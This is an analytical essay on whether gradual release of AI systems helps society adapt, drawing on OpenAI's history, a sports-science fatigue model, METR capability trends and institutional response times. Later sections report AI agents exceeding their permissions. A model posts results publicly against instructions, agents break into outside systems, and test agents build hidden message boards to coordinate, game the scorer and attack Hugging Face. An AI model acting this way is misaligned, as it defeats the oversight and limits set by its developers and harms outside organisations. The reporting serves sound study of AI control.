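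In an investing experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026), a chatbot promoting the worse of two index funds reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Disclosing that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in people's choice did not weaken its influence.

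## What do AI developers say gradual release achieves?

OpenAI has argued since 2019 that it is safer to release powerful AI in steps. It calls its current approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems so that the company and society can learn from each one. There is good evidence that developers learn about faults in their own systems this way. The evidence for benefits to society is weaker, because OpenAI has mostly described what people would have time to do rather than what they have done.

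### One model in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company first released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then versions with 355 million, 774 million and finally the full 1.5 billion over the next nine months. OpenAI called this staged release, and its purpose was to give people time to study the models, discuss what they meant for society and check the effects of each stage.

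The pauses produced useful information. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it was more willing to release the full model because the last increase was small. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

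The pauses did less for society's defences. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing, and a website uses it to check 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 495 articles written by people. OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew.

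OpenAI also had only partial control over the pace of release. By August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large.

Unlike with later releases, OpenAI had already trained the largest version of GPT-2 while the public was using a smaller one, so it could test the largest version directly. When a company releases a series of new systems, it may not have built the next one yet, and then it has to guess how that system will behave from the current one.

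### From studying misuse to preparing society

In 2020 OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to a more capable model, GPT-3, through an online service. Two years later, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that it had learned far more about misuse this way than it could have from research alone. The misuse often differed from the kinds it had feared most.

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a much broader claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI systems generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one, because people could experience the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. He wanted to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". He added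 that it was hard to plan without experience because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He also said that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the drawbacks of release, such as helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with great caution, as OpenAI had treated GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted an early wording in which OpenAI called its caution over GPT-2 "disproportionate" to the model's apparent power. The company later changed this to "outsized".

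Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected to this history. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports him saying that GPT-2's staged release was already iterative deployment, and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. He worried that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

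Brundage's argument is stronger. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that does not show that the caution was a mistake. As Mowshowitz points out, releasing GPT-2 in stages allowed OpenAI to find out whether it was dangerous while it could still hold back the rest. After the mild influenza pandemic of 2009, many governments took the mild outcome as evidence that their precautions had been unnecessary and let their defences run down.

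More recently, OpenAI has put more emphasis on what society itself must build. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that society finds ways to "co-evolve" with technology, but also calls for an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity, which required encryption, shared standards, monitoring and emergency teams. In 2026 Altman and Pachocki defined AI resilience as the people, organisations and systems that society "could put in place" to foresee disruption caused by AI, withstand it, adjust to it and recover quickly. This is nearly the same as societal capacity, and "could" correctly implies that society still has to build it. Altman and Pachocki also wanted an international organisation to make it possible to slow AI development when resilience falls behind, so they evidently did not expect gradual release to be enough.

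### Five benefits, and who has to produce them

OpenAI's writings contain at least five separate claims about what gradual release achieves. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Claimed benefit | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers find faults | The company | It blocks a kind of misuse that its tests had missed |
| Users learn | Each user | People stop trusting a quotation just because a chatbot supplied it |
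| Institutions build defences | Firms, schools, regulators | Banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity |
| Governments and the public take notice | Politicians and voters | A minister who has used a chatbot takes warnings about stronger ones seriously |
| No sudden jump arrives | All the leading developers | Several modest disruptions replace one large one |

The first four are versions of the learning claim, and the last is the spreading claim. They could all be true even if exposure left society no stronger than if it had never encountered AI. Altman compared a gradual arrival only with a sudden one, because he thought stopping AI forever was neither possible nor desirable. But developers can also release a system later.

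The best argument against waiting is that delaying releases without slowing development makes the eventual jump larger. If a company improved its systems in private for three years, the public would encounter three years of progress at once. But releases can also speed up development, so public release may lead to smaller steps that come faster. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a starting gun that set off a huge increase in spending on AI.

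People may also learn less from a release than the system's capabilities would suggest. In its 2025 recommendations, OpenAI said that computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, yet daily life had changed little. It called the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". Someone who uses a powerful system only to find recipes gets little practice at handling its dangers and may conclude that it has none.

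### What OpenAI learned from a model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provides the best evidence that developers find faults by using their systems. It describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use and monitored it. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. For example, OpenAI told it to post some results only on an internal messaging system, but it also posted them on a public website.

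The company's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. It paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, and not just each action separately, and can pause the work.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model was doing.

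OpenAI then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no successful serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

This is close to the full cycle that Bernardi and colleagues recommend to societies, from identifying a risk to checking whether the remedy works. However, OpenAI is the only source for this account and did not report the number of failures. The model also made its public post during an internal evaluation, not in everyday work, so longer and more realistic tests might have revealed some of the problems without any deployment.

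Learning these lessons did not require anyone outside OpenAI to use the model. The episode therefore supports restricted release much more strongly than public release. It shows only that the developer learned from the model. Outsiders learned about the problem by reading OpenAI's account, which required no exposure.

Even so, the restrictions did not contain every effect. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public posting, but other people had already seen the model's method for speeding up the training of a small language model and used it in their own work. This did no obvious harm, but withdrawing a posting does not stop people from using what they have already copied.

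Some later incidents did more harm to outsiders. In the months before November 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had broken into the systems of several companies and into government systems. Altman called these incidents learning experiences and said the only known way to make AI safe was through contact with reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in The New York Times. OpenAI may well have learned from the break-ins, but other organisations bore the risk without having agreed to take part.

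### Will the next system be like this one?

Iterative deployment works best if AI improves in small steps and lessons from one system apply to the next. Even if the steps are small, the lessons may not carry over. If a bridge can carry at most 20 tonnes, lorries of 17, 18 and 19 tonnes will cross it safely, and a driver who has watched them may wrongly conclude that one of 21 tonnes will too.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that gradual release works best when developers release systems very often and change little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), by members of MIRI, gives the example of Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. A board game is easier to master than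 most work, so this may not be typical, but it shows that AI can pass through the whole range of professional ability before people have had much time to adjust.

Mowshowitz thinks that some future models will differ from their predecessors in ways that make existing safety methods fail. The greater capability that causes these failures could also make them more dangerous. For example, human reviewers might catch nearly every harmful plan that five successive models produce, but those results would be little help with a sixth model that can write plans the reviewers do not understand. He still supports iterative deployment for now, provided developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

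OpenAI accepts part of this objection. In its 2025 statement, it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and says it may limit risky systems to trusted users. The July 2026 episode is the best evidence that developers learn from use, but it is also evidence that the lessons can go out of date with the next system, since the new model's persistence exposed weaknesses that earlier models had not.

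In 2023 Altman also expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", because AI might speed up its own development. If so, society would have the least time to learn when the systems were most powerful.

### If society changes slowly anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see much less danger of a sudden jump. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They mean that people control how it is used, and that its effects, which could still be large, will take decades because organisations change slowly.

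"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between the invention of an AI method, the development of products that use it, and the spread of those products through society. Its main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers' jobs, and the gains were hard to find in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Similarly, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Regulation slows adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous. After automated trading apparently contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

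If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption gives society most of its time to adapt, and a developer's release schedule matters less. This is more reassuring about jobs than about crime, because a hospital may need years to reorganise its work around a new system, while a fraudster can start using it the same day. The hospital may be just as slow to adopt the defences it needs against fraud.

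In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They want serious reforms to institutions, and call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks. If resilience is still neglected more than seven years after GPT-2, gradual release has not been enough to build it.

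### Trying out safeguards early

Developers can also apply the idea of early release to safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that mature methods for managing AI risks could take decades to develop. He recommends that companies publish imperfect safety commitments early and keep revising them. In an "if-then commitment", for example, a company promises to add particular protections if its AI becomes able to help with a serious cyberattack. By late 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published such policies and described them as preliminary, but they had made few public revisions.

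Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His argument doesn't depend on releasing AI systems early, though. A company can replace a badly written safety policy the next day, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. He also notes that governments find it much harder than companies to revise their rules, because each change to a law can start a new political fight. Institutions may therefore learn from a series of releases more slowly than developers do.

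### An argument that suits the company

Gradual release also lets OpenAI sell its products while it learns about them. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that the company's newer view of AI progress fits its commercial strategy. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is primarily a business decision, and that safety currently supports the same choice essentially by coincidence. Altman says safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

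A company's commercial interest in release is a reason to look for outside evidence, and to check whether the company holds systems back when its own reasoning requires it. The argument may still be right, just as a vaccine may work even though the pharmacist who recommends it profits from the sale. OpenAI held back GPT-2 and paused its long-running model in 2026, but only its own staff could use the paused model, so pausing it presumably cost less money than withdrawing a popular product would.

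Statements that go against a company's interest deserve extra weight. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), and Cawley (2026) quotes his warning in the headline *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*. OpenAI has argued more prominently than any other company for gradual release, yet one of its senior leaders does not think this approach has prepared society for what is coming. This does not prove that the earlier releases failed, because society might be even less prepared without them. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

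## How fast can the dose rise before adaptation falls behind?

If every exposure does harm first and good later, a dose that grows fast enough will do more harm than good, because most of it is too recent to have done its good. In a simple model from sports science, with plausible values for an athlete, the limit is a training load that doubles about once a month. Nobody has measured the limit for a society, but one of the main measures of AI capability doubles every few months, while laws and school curricula take years to change.

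### Fitness and fatigue

Calvert and Banister (1976), in *A Systems Model of the Effects of Training on Physical Performance*, tried to predict a university swimmer's times over 100 metres from his training. Their first model assumed that training only builds fitness, so it predicted that he would keep improving through weeks when he swam up to 12 kilometres a day. Instead, he was too tired to swim fast. They then modelled each session as adding both fitness, which fades slowly, and fatigue, which starts out larger but fades sooner. The revised model predicted slow times during heavy training and fast ones after it eased, which is what coaches see when athletes rest before a competition. It still mispredicted many individual results, which the researchers attributed partly to the swimmer's late nights and occasional parties as a first-year student.

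In its standard form, the model is:

net effect today = k1 × G − k2 × H

G and H are both sums of all past doses of training. A dose that is s days old counts for e^(−s/τ1) of its original size in G and e^(−s/τ2) in H, so it fades to about 37% after τ1 days in G and τ2 days in H. The weights k1 and k2 set the initial size of the gain and the fatigue. For the swimmer, τ1 was 50 days, τ2 was 15 days, and fatigue had twice the weight of the gain.

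### One dose, a steady dose and a growing dose

Take k1 = 1, k2 = 2, τ1 = 45 and τ2 = 15, which are close to the swimmer's values. After s days, a single dose of 1 is worth e^(−s/45) − 2e^(−s/15). On the first day that is 1 − 2 = −1, so the athlete is worse off. The dose breaks even when the two terms are equal:

s × (1/15 − 1/45) = ln 2, so s = 22.5 × ln 2 ≈ 16 days

A dose helps most after about 40 days (22.5 × ln 6), when its benefit and harm are fading at the same speed. Its net benefit is then only 0.27, about a quarter of the net harm at the start. *Mathematical Modeling and Optimization of Athletic Performance* (Ceddia, Bondell and Taylor, 2025) gives general formulas for both times.

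If the athlete trains by the same amount, w, every day, the fading gains add up to about 45w and the fading costs to 2 × 15w = 30w, so the net effect settles at about 15w. For the first 45 days, the athlete is worse off than without training, and the low point comes around day 16. A coach who judged the programme after a month would wrongly conclude that it did harm.

If the dose grows exponentially at a rate g per day, the dose from s days ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gs). Old doses therefore count for less, as if they had faded faster. For each unit of today's dose, the gains now add up to 1/(g + 1/45) and the costs to 2/(g + 1/15). The net effect is positive only if:

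1/(g + 1/45) > 2/(g + 1/15)

g + 1/15 > 2g + 2/45

g < 1/45

A quantity growing at 1/45 a day doubles in 45 × ln 2 ≈ 31 days. *New perspectives for the fitness fatigue model* (Montmain, Couturier and Dray, 2026) rewrites the model in control-engineering terms, and its general formula gives the same limit when the growth rate is put into it. The table shows what happens on either side of the limit, in units of today's dose.

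| The dose doubles every | Gain | Cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (steady dose) | 45 | 30 | +15 |
| 120 days | 35.7 | 27.6 | +8.1 |
| 60 days | 29.6 | 25.6 | +4.0 |
| 31 days | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 15 days | 14.6 | 17.7 | −3.1 |

If an athlete's training dose has been doubling every 31 days for a long time, the athlete did half of all their training in the last 31 days. Half of that recent training is still in or near the stage where it hurts.

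### What the calculation can and cannot support

The figure of 31 days is an illustration, not an estimate for societies, and it is uncertain even for athletes. With the swimmer's own values, which include a short delay before fitness appears, the limit is a doubling every 50 days. Ceddia and colleagues also give averages for eight people who trained on exercise bikes for 14 weeks, whose fatigue faded over 1.9 days. With those averages, the limit is a doubling about every two days. In *Modeling the Responses to Resistance Training in an Animal Experiment Study*, the two time constants were 5.3 and 4.3 days.

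The model often fits past results well. In a study of nine swimmers, it accounted for about 79% of the variation in performance on average. But when Ceddia's group used it to calculate the best possible training plan, the result was to train as hard as possible every day and then stop completely just before the competition. The model predicted that 14 weeks of this would improve the cyclists' performance by more than 400 million units, compared with the 33 units by which they had actually improved.

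The basic model wrongly assumes that a unit of training causes the same fatigue however much the athlete has trained recently. In 2003 the sports scientist Thierry Busso proposed a version in which recent training increases the fatigue caused by the next session. Fatigue then grows roughly with the square of the dose, while the fitness gain grows only in proportion to it, so a dose that keeps growing exponentially eventually does net harm, at any rate of growth. The fitness gained from each unit of training may also shrink. By the swimmer's fourth season, a unit of training added about a quarter as much fitness as in his first, for about the same fatigue. If k1 falls to a quarter of its value in the worked example, a steady dose leaves the athlete 19w worse off for as long as it continues, and the benefit appears only when training eases.

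Two conclusions seem likely to hold despite these problems. There is a limit to how fast the dose can rise wherever exposure does harm before it brings benefits, and that limit depends on how fast the person or society exposed recovers and learns. If everything in the worked example took ten times as long, the dose could double only every 312 days. The model can't show that a society gains anything from exposure, because it assumes a gain from every dose. It also can't represent a dose that kills the athlete.

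### Do sudden increases injure athletes?

Sports scientists have also studied whether sudden increases in training cause injuries. The usual measure is the acute:chronic workload ratio, which is the past week's training load divided by the average weekly load of the past three or four weeks. The first study to use it for injuries followed elite cricket fast bowlers. According to *Wearable sensors for monitoring the internal and external workload of the athlete*, bowlers with a ratio of 0.99 or less had a 4% chance of injury in the following week, and those with a ratio of 1.5 or more had two to four times that risk.

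Coaches widely adopted the ratio, and many tried to keep it between about 0.8 and 1.3. But *A new statistical approach to training load and injury risk* points out that analysts choose the time windows more or less arbitrarily, and with so many choices they are likely to find some pattern by chance. *Beyond the Neutral Spine*, a 2026 review of back injuries in weightlifting, adds that the ratio predicts injuries inconsistently across sports and has a problem called "mathematical coupling", because the latest week usually counts in both halves of the fraction. Suppose a bowler does 100 units a week for three weeks and then 200. His load has doubled, but the four-week average is now 125, so the ratio is only 1.6. A bowler who does a gentle 50 units after three weeks off has a ratio of 4.

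Studies that used other measures of load found conflicting relationships between load and injury. *Training Load and Fatigue Marker Associations with Injury and Illness*, a systematic review, describes one study in which bowlers with a high average load over four weeks had fewer injuries, and another in which bowling more than 100 overs in 17 days raised the risk 1.8-fold. Among Australian footballers, those who ran a middling distance over three weeks (73 to 87 kilometres) had 5.5 times the risk of those who ran less or more. This last result has no obvious explanation and may well be chance.

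The best tests of the workload ratio came later. In 2021, Dalen-Lorentsen and colleagues published a trial of 482 elite youth footballers in which randomly chosen teams used the ratio to plan their training. Their players had about as many health problems as players on the other teams. In 2025, Frandsen and colleagues reported on 5,205 runners and compared each run with the runner's longest in the previous 30 days. Runs that were 10 to 30% longer had about a 64% higher rate of overuse injury, and runs more than twice as long had more than double the rate, a danger the workload ratio did not detect.

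There is decent evidence that a single large jump beyond anything recent is dangerous, but poor evidence for any safe weekly rate of increase. If the same is true of societies, the size of the largest step may matter more than the average pace. If a developer released many small updates and then one very different system, the small updates would do little to prepare society for it.

### How fast is AI changing?

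METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

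The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons.

New systems arrive faster than the horizon doubles. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. The uncertainty range for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the increase is very unclear. METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, includes a main OpenAI model every two months on average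 between August 2025 and April 2026, and METR does not test every release.

Progress may also be speeding up, which would make any fixed limit easier to cross. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a set of benchmarks had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The cause is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration since 2024, but mostly in programming and mathematics. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

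### How fast do institutions respond?

Software patching is among the fastest responses anyone has measured. In its 2024 report on data breaches, Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. Mass attacks on such flaws typically began within about five days.

Retraining takes longer to help. In 2018, Card, Kluve and Weber pooled 207 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people and found that job training had almost no effect on employment in the first year after a course, with clearer benefits only after two or three years. As in the fitness-fatigue model, the loss comes first, because people in a classroom are not earning, and the gain comes later.

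The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose systems like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out 19 months later, so legislators had to add them before the Act passed. England began reviewing its school curriculum in July 2024. When the review ended in November 2025, the government planned for schools to start teaching the new curriculum in September 2028.

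| Response | Time | Doublings of the AI time horizon, at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations patch half of the serious flaws under attack | 55 days | 0.5 |
| Job training raises employment | 2 to 3 years after the course | 7 to 10 |
| The EU passes the AI Act | 39 months | 11 |
| England changes its school curriculum | 50 months (planned) | 14 |

The last column is not a forecast, because fourteen doublings would be a 16,000-fold increase and the trend may well break before then. The column also applies today's pace to laws that mostly went through when progress was slower. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year.

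Institutions can also move much faster than their average. Britain's Coronavirus Act went through Parliament in six days in March 2020, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. Groups that had a plan ready likewise shaped the Swiss flood reforms. Preparation can therefore speed up the response to a shock if someone has foreseen roughly what kind of shock it will be.

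The athlete in the worked example could cope with a dose that doubled every 3.6 months (110 days), since the limit was a doubling every 31 days. An institution with the same proportions could cope with that growth only if the harm from each dose faded over about 53 days or less. If the harm from new cyberattacks faded as slowly as organisations patch, halving every 55 days, the limit would be a doubling about every five and a half months, and attacks that doubled every 3.6 months would grow too fast for the defence to keep up. Nearly every input to this calculation comes from swimmers, but it suggests that even one of society's faster responses is not comfortably fast enough, and schools and legislatures are far slower. Society can either slow the dose's growth or speed up its own response, and proposals to slow AI development aim to slow the growth.

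### Does slow adoption keep the dose small?

A time horizon measures what AI can do, not the dose that reaches society. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people adopt AI much more slowly than it improves, so the dose grows more slowly than any benchmark score. The adoption figures partly support this.

| Measure of use | Earlier | Later | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American workers who use generative AI at work | 40.7% (November 2025) | 45.2% (May 2026) | About 40 months |
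| Share of American working hours that involve it | 0.5–3.5% (August 2024) | 6.3% (May 2026) | 6 to 25 months |
| People at large firms who report scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | About 21 months |

All three measures grew more slowly than the time horizon. The first row and the later figure in the second are from Nordqvist (2026), *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, and the third row is from a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), *The state of AI in 2026*. Europe looks similar to America. In a European Central Bank survey, 44% of euro area workers used AI at least weekly but only about 18% used it daily (Business Quarter, *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%*, 2026).

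The effects have been smaller still. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. The executives expected it to cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years, which a workforce could adapt to. However, Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that adoption figures depend heavily on whether firms are asked if they pay for a chatbot, use one somewhere or profit from one.

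Even if the dose starts small because few people use AI, it can grow quickly while adoption is slow, because it depends on the strength of the exposure as well as its duration. When a company upgrades its chatbot, everyone who already uses it gets the stronger system at once. If the hours people spend with AI double every 25 months and the strength of each hour's exposure doubles every 3.6 months, the dose doubles every 3.1 months.

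The reply must then be that people don't use most of the added strength, and some evidence also supports this. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. The benchmark trends implied that the best systems in September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The comparison implies that the real length was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and that at OpenAI it had grown much more slowly since June than forecast. The benchmark figure is a reconstruction from a different index, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but these problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that AI does worse on messy ones.

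For jobs, then, the dose is probably rising more slowly than the benchmarks. Fraud, cyberattacks and other misuse depend on whether the attacker adopts AI, and hardly at all on whether the victim does. Attacks on software also resemble METR's tasks more than most office work does, because they are technical and the attacker can tell at once whether they succeeded. In the McKinsey survey, the share of people at smaller organisations who reported scaling up AI agents stayed flat at 22%. Those organisations may get little practice with the new systems before someone uses one against them.

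## What has exposure to AI built so far, and what has it worn down?

Since 2022, AI releases and accidents have prompted governments, schools and companies to write many new rules, but hardly anyone has tested whether those rules reduce harm. There is somewhat better evidence that people lose skills, or fail to acquire them, when they rely on AI, though most of it comes from short studies.

### Little evidence on what works

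The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the measures a society can take against AI risks into four groups. The first makes a shock less likely or less severe, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The second keeps essential services running during the shock, for example by cutting infected computers off from the rest of a network. The third restores what was lost, for example from offline back-ups, and the fourth leaves society less vulnerable next time, for example by reporting incidents to a body that can learn from them. The report found little concrete evidence of how well most of these measures work against AI risks.

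Their examples mostly come from older hazards. Offline back-ups help a hospital recover from ransomware, and would presumably still help if the attacker used AI. But nobody knows how well they would work if such attacks became ten times as frequent.

Funding for resilience was also small. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in total in grants for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but resilience to AI was only one of several causes the money was meant for. By comparison, the companies behind Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, pledged $500 billion over four years. Bengio's group says spending on resilience is low partly because it benefits everyone a little, so no single company has much reason to pay for it.

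### How to measure capacity

To find out whether exposure has built capacity, researchers would have to measure capacity at least twice. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues tried out on Australia, offers possible indicators. For cyberattacks, a country's reliance on digital services would indicate its vulnerability. How quickly organisations install patches and how many people use GitHub, a site where programmers share code, would indicate how well it copes. The supply of new security specialists would indicate how well it adapts over the longer term. A government could collect these figures every year and compare itself with countries that took up AI earlier or later. Gandhi and colleagues leave repeated measurement to future work.

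A good preparedness score doesn't guarantee a good response. For biological risks, the Australian trial drew on the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 had ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world. Both then had high death tolls from COVID-19, although a 2023 analysis found that countries with higher scores tended to do better once it adjusted for age and unreported deaths.

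The framework also left out the risk of losing control of AI systems, because nobody had defined that risk well enough to choose indicators for it. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried to fill part of this gap in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, which examines how much a company that supplies AI agents adds to society's resilience or takes away from it. Their 16 indicators include whether someone can halt an agent quickly, and whether the company puts right the harm its agents cause and makes incidents public.

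Simons and colleagues tested the method on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was strongest where safety also helps sell products, as with security software and tools for checking an agent's identity. It was weakest where a commitment could cost the company money, as with fixed limits on risk, remedies for people harmed and public reports of incidents. The indicator for risk thresholds matched more passages than any other, yet firm limits were among the weak points, so counting mentions alone would have been misleading. The method covers what a company says in public, and they could not check what Microsoft does in practice.

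### Rules that followed releases

Without good measurements, the next best evidence is the timing of new rules and institutions. The table lists some of the clearer cases.

| Trigger | What followed | Did the trigger cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | New York City's schools block it in January 2023 and lift the block in May | Almost certainly |
| Samsung engineers paste confidential code into ChatGPT, spring 2023 | Samsung bans such tools on company devices, May 2023 | Almost certainly |
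| ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4, 2022–2023 | Britain announces an institute to test advanced AI, November 2023 | Probably |
| Voters in New Hampshire receive calls in a faked voice of President Biden, January 2024 | The American telecoms regulator rules that AI voices in unsolicited automated calls are illegal, February 2024 | Largely, but it had opened an inquiry the previous November |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The EU's AI Act comes into force, August 2024 | Only in part, because the Commission had proposed it in 2021 |

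These are examples of learning. The fastest responses came from institutions that could act alone under existing powers. The telecoms regulator needed less than three weeks because it only had to interpret a 1991 law.

It is harder to say whether the public had to be exposed. New York's schools could hardly have worked out their policy without knowing what pupils would do with a chatbot. But the British institute tests some models before release, which requires access to the models, not millions of users, though public release probably helped create the political will to found the institute.

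A rule also counts as capacity only if it has an effect. In surveys by the research organisation RAND, 23% of American school districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2023, and 48% had done so a year later. By then, the share was 67% among low-poverty districts and 39% among high-poverty ones. The surveys did not test whether the training helped teachers or pupils.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

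The best-documented AI incident so far began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started a test of its models' hacking skills. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to break into a practice target alone and retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks were impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents looking for ways to cheat, most of which had impossible tasks, then found a way to leave one another messages. Within days about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Their main goal seems to have been to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but wrongly believed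 that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined mainly one week of activity. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, although METR says that any important removals are noted in it. METR also admits that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

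The attack followed several near misses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, agents overloaded the same internal system and caused an outage. A security team rebuilt the system, which wiped the message board, without the people leading the response knowing that the board existed. After the tests resumed, agents soon built a new message board.

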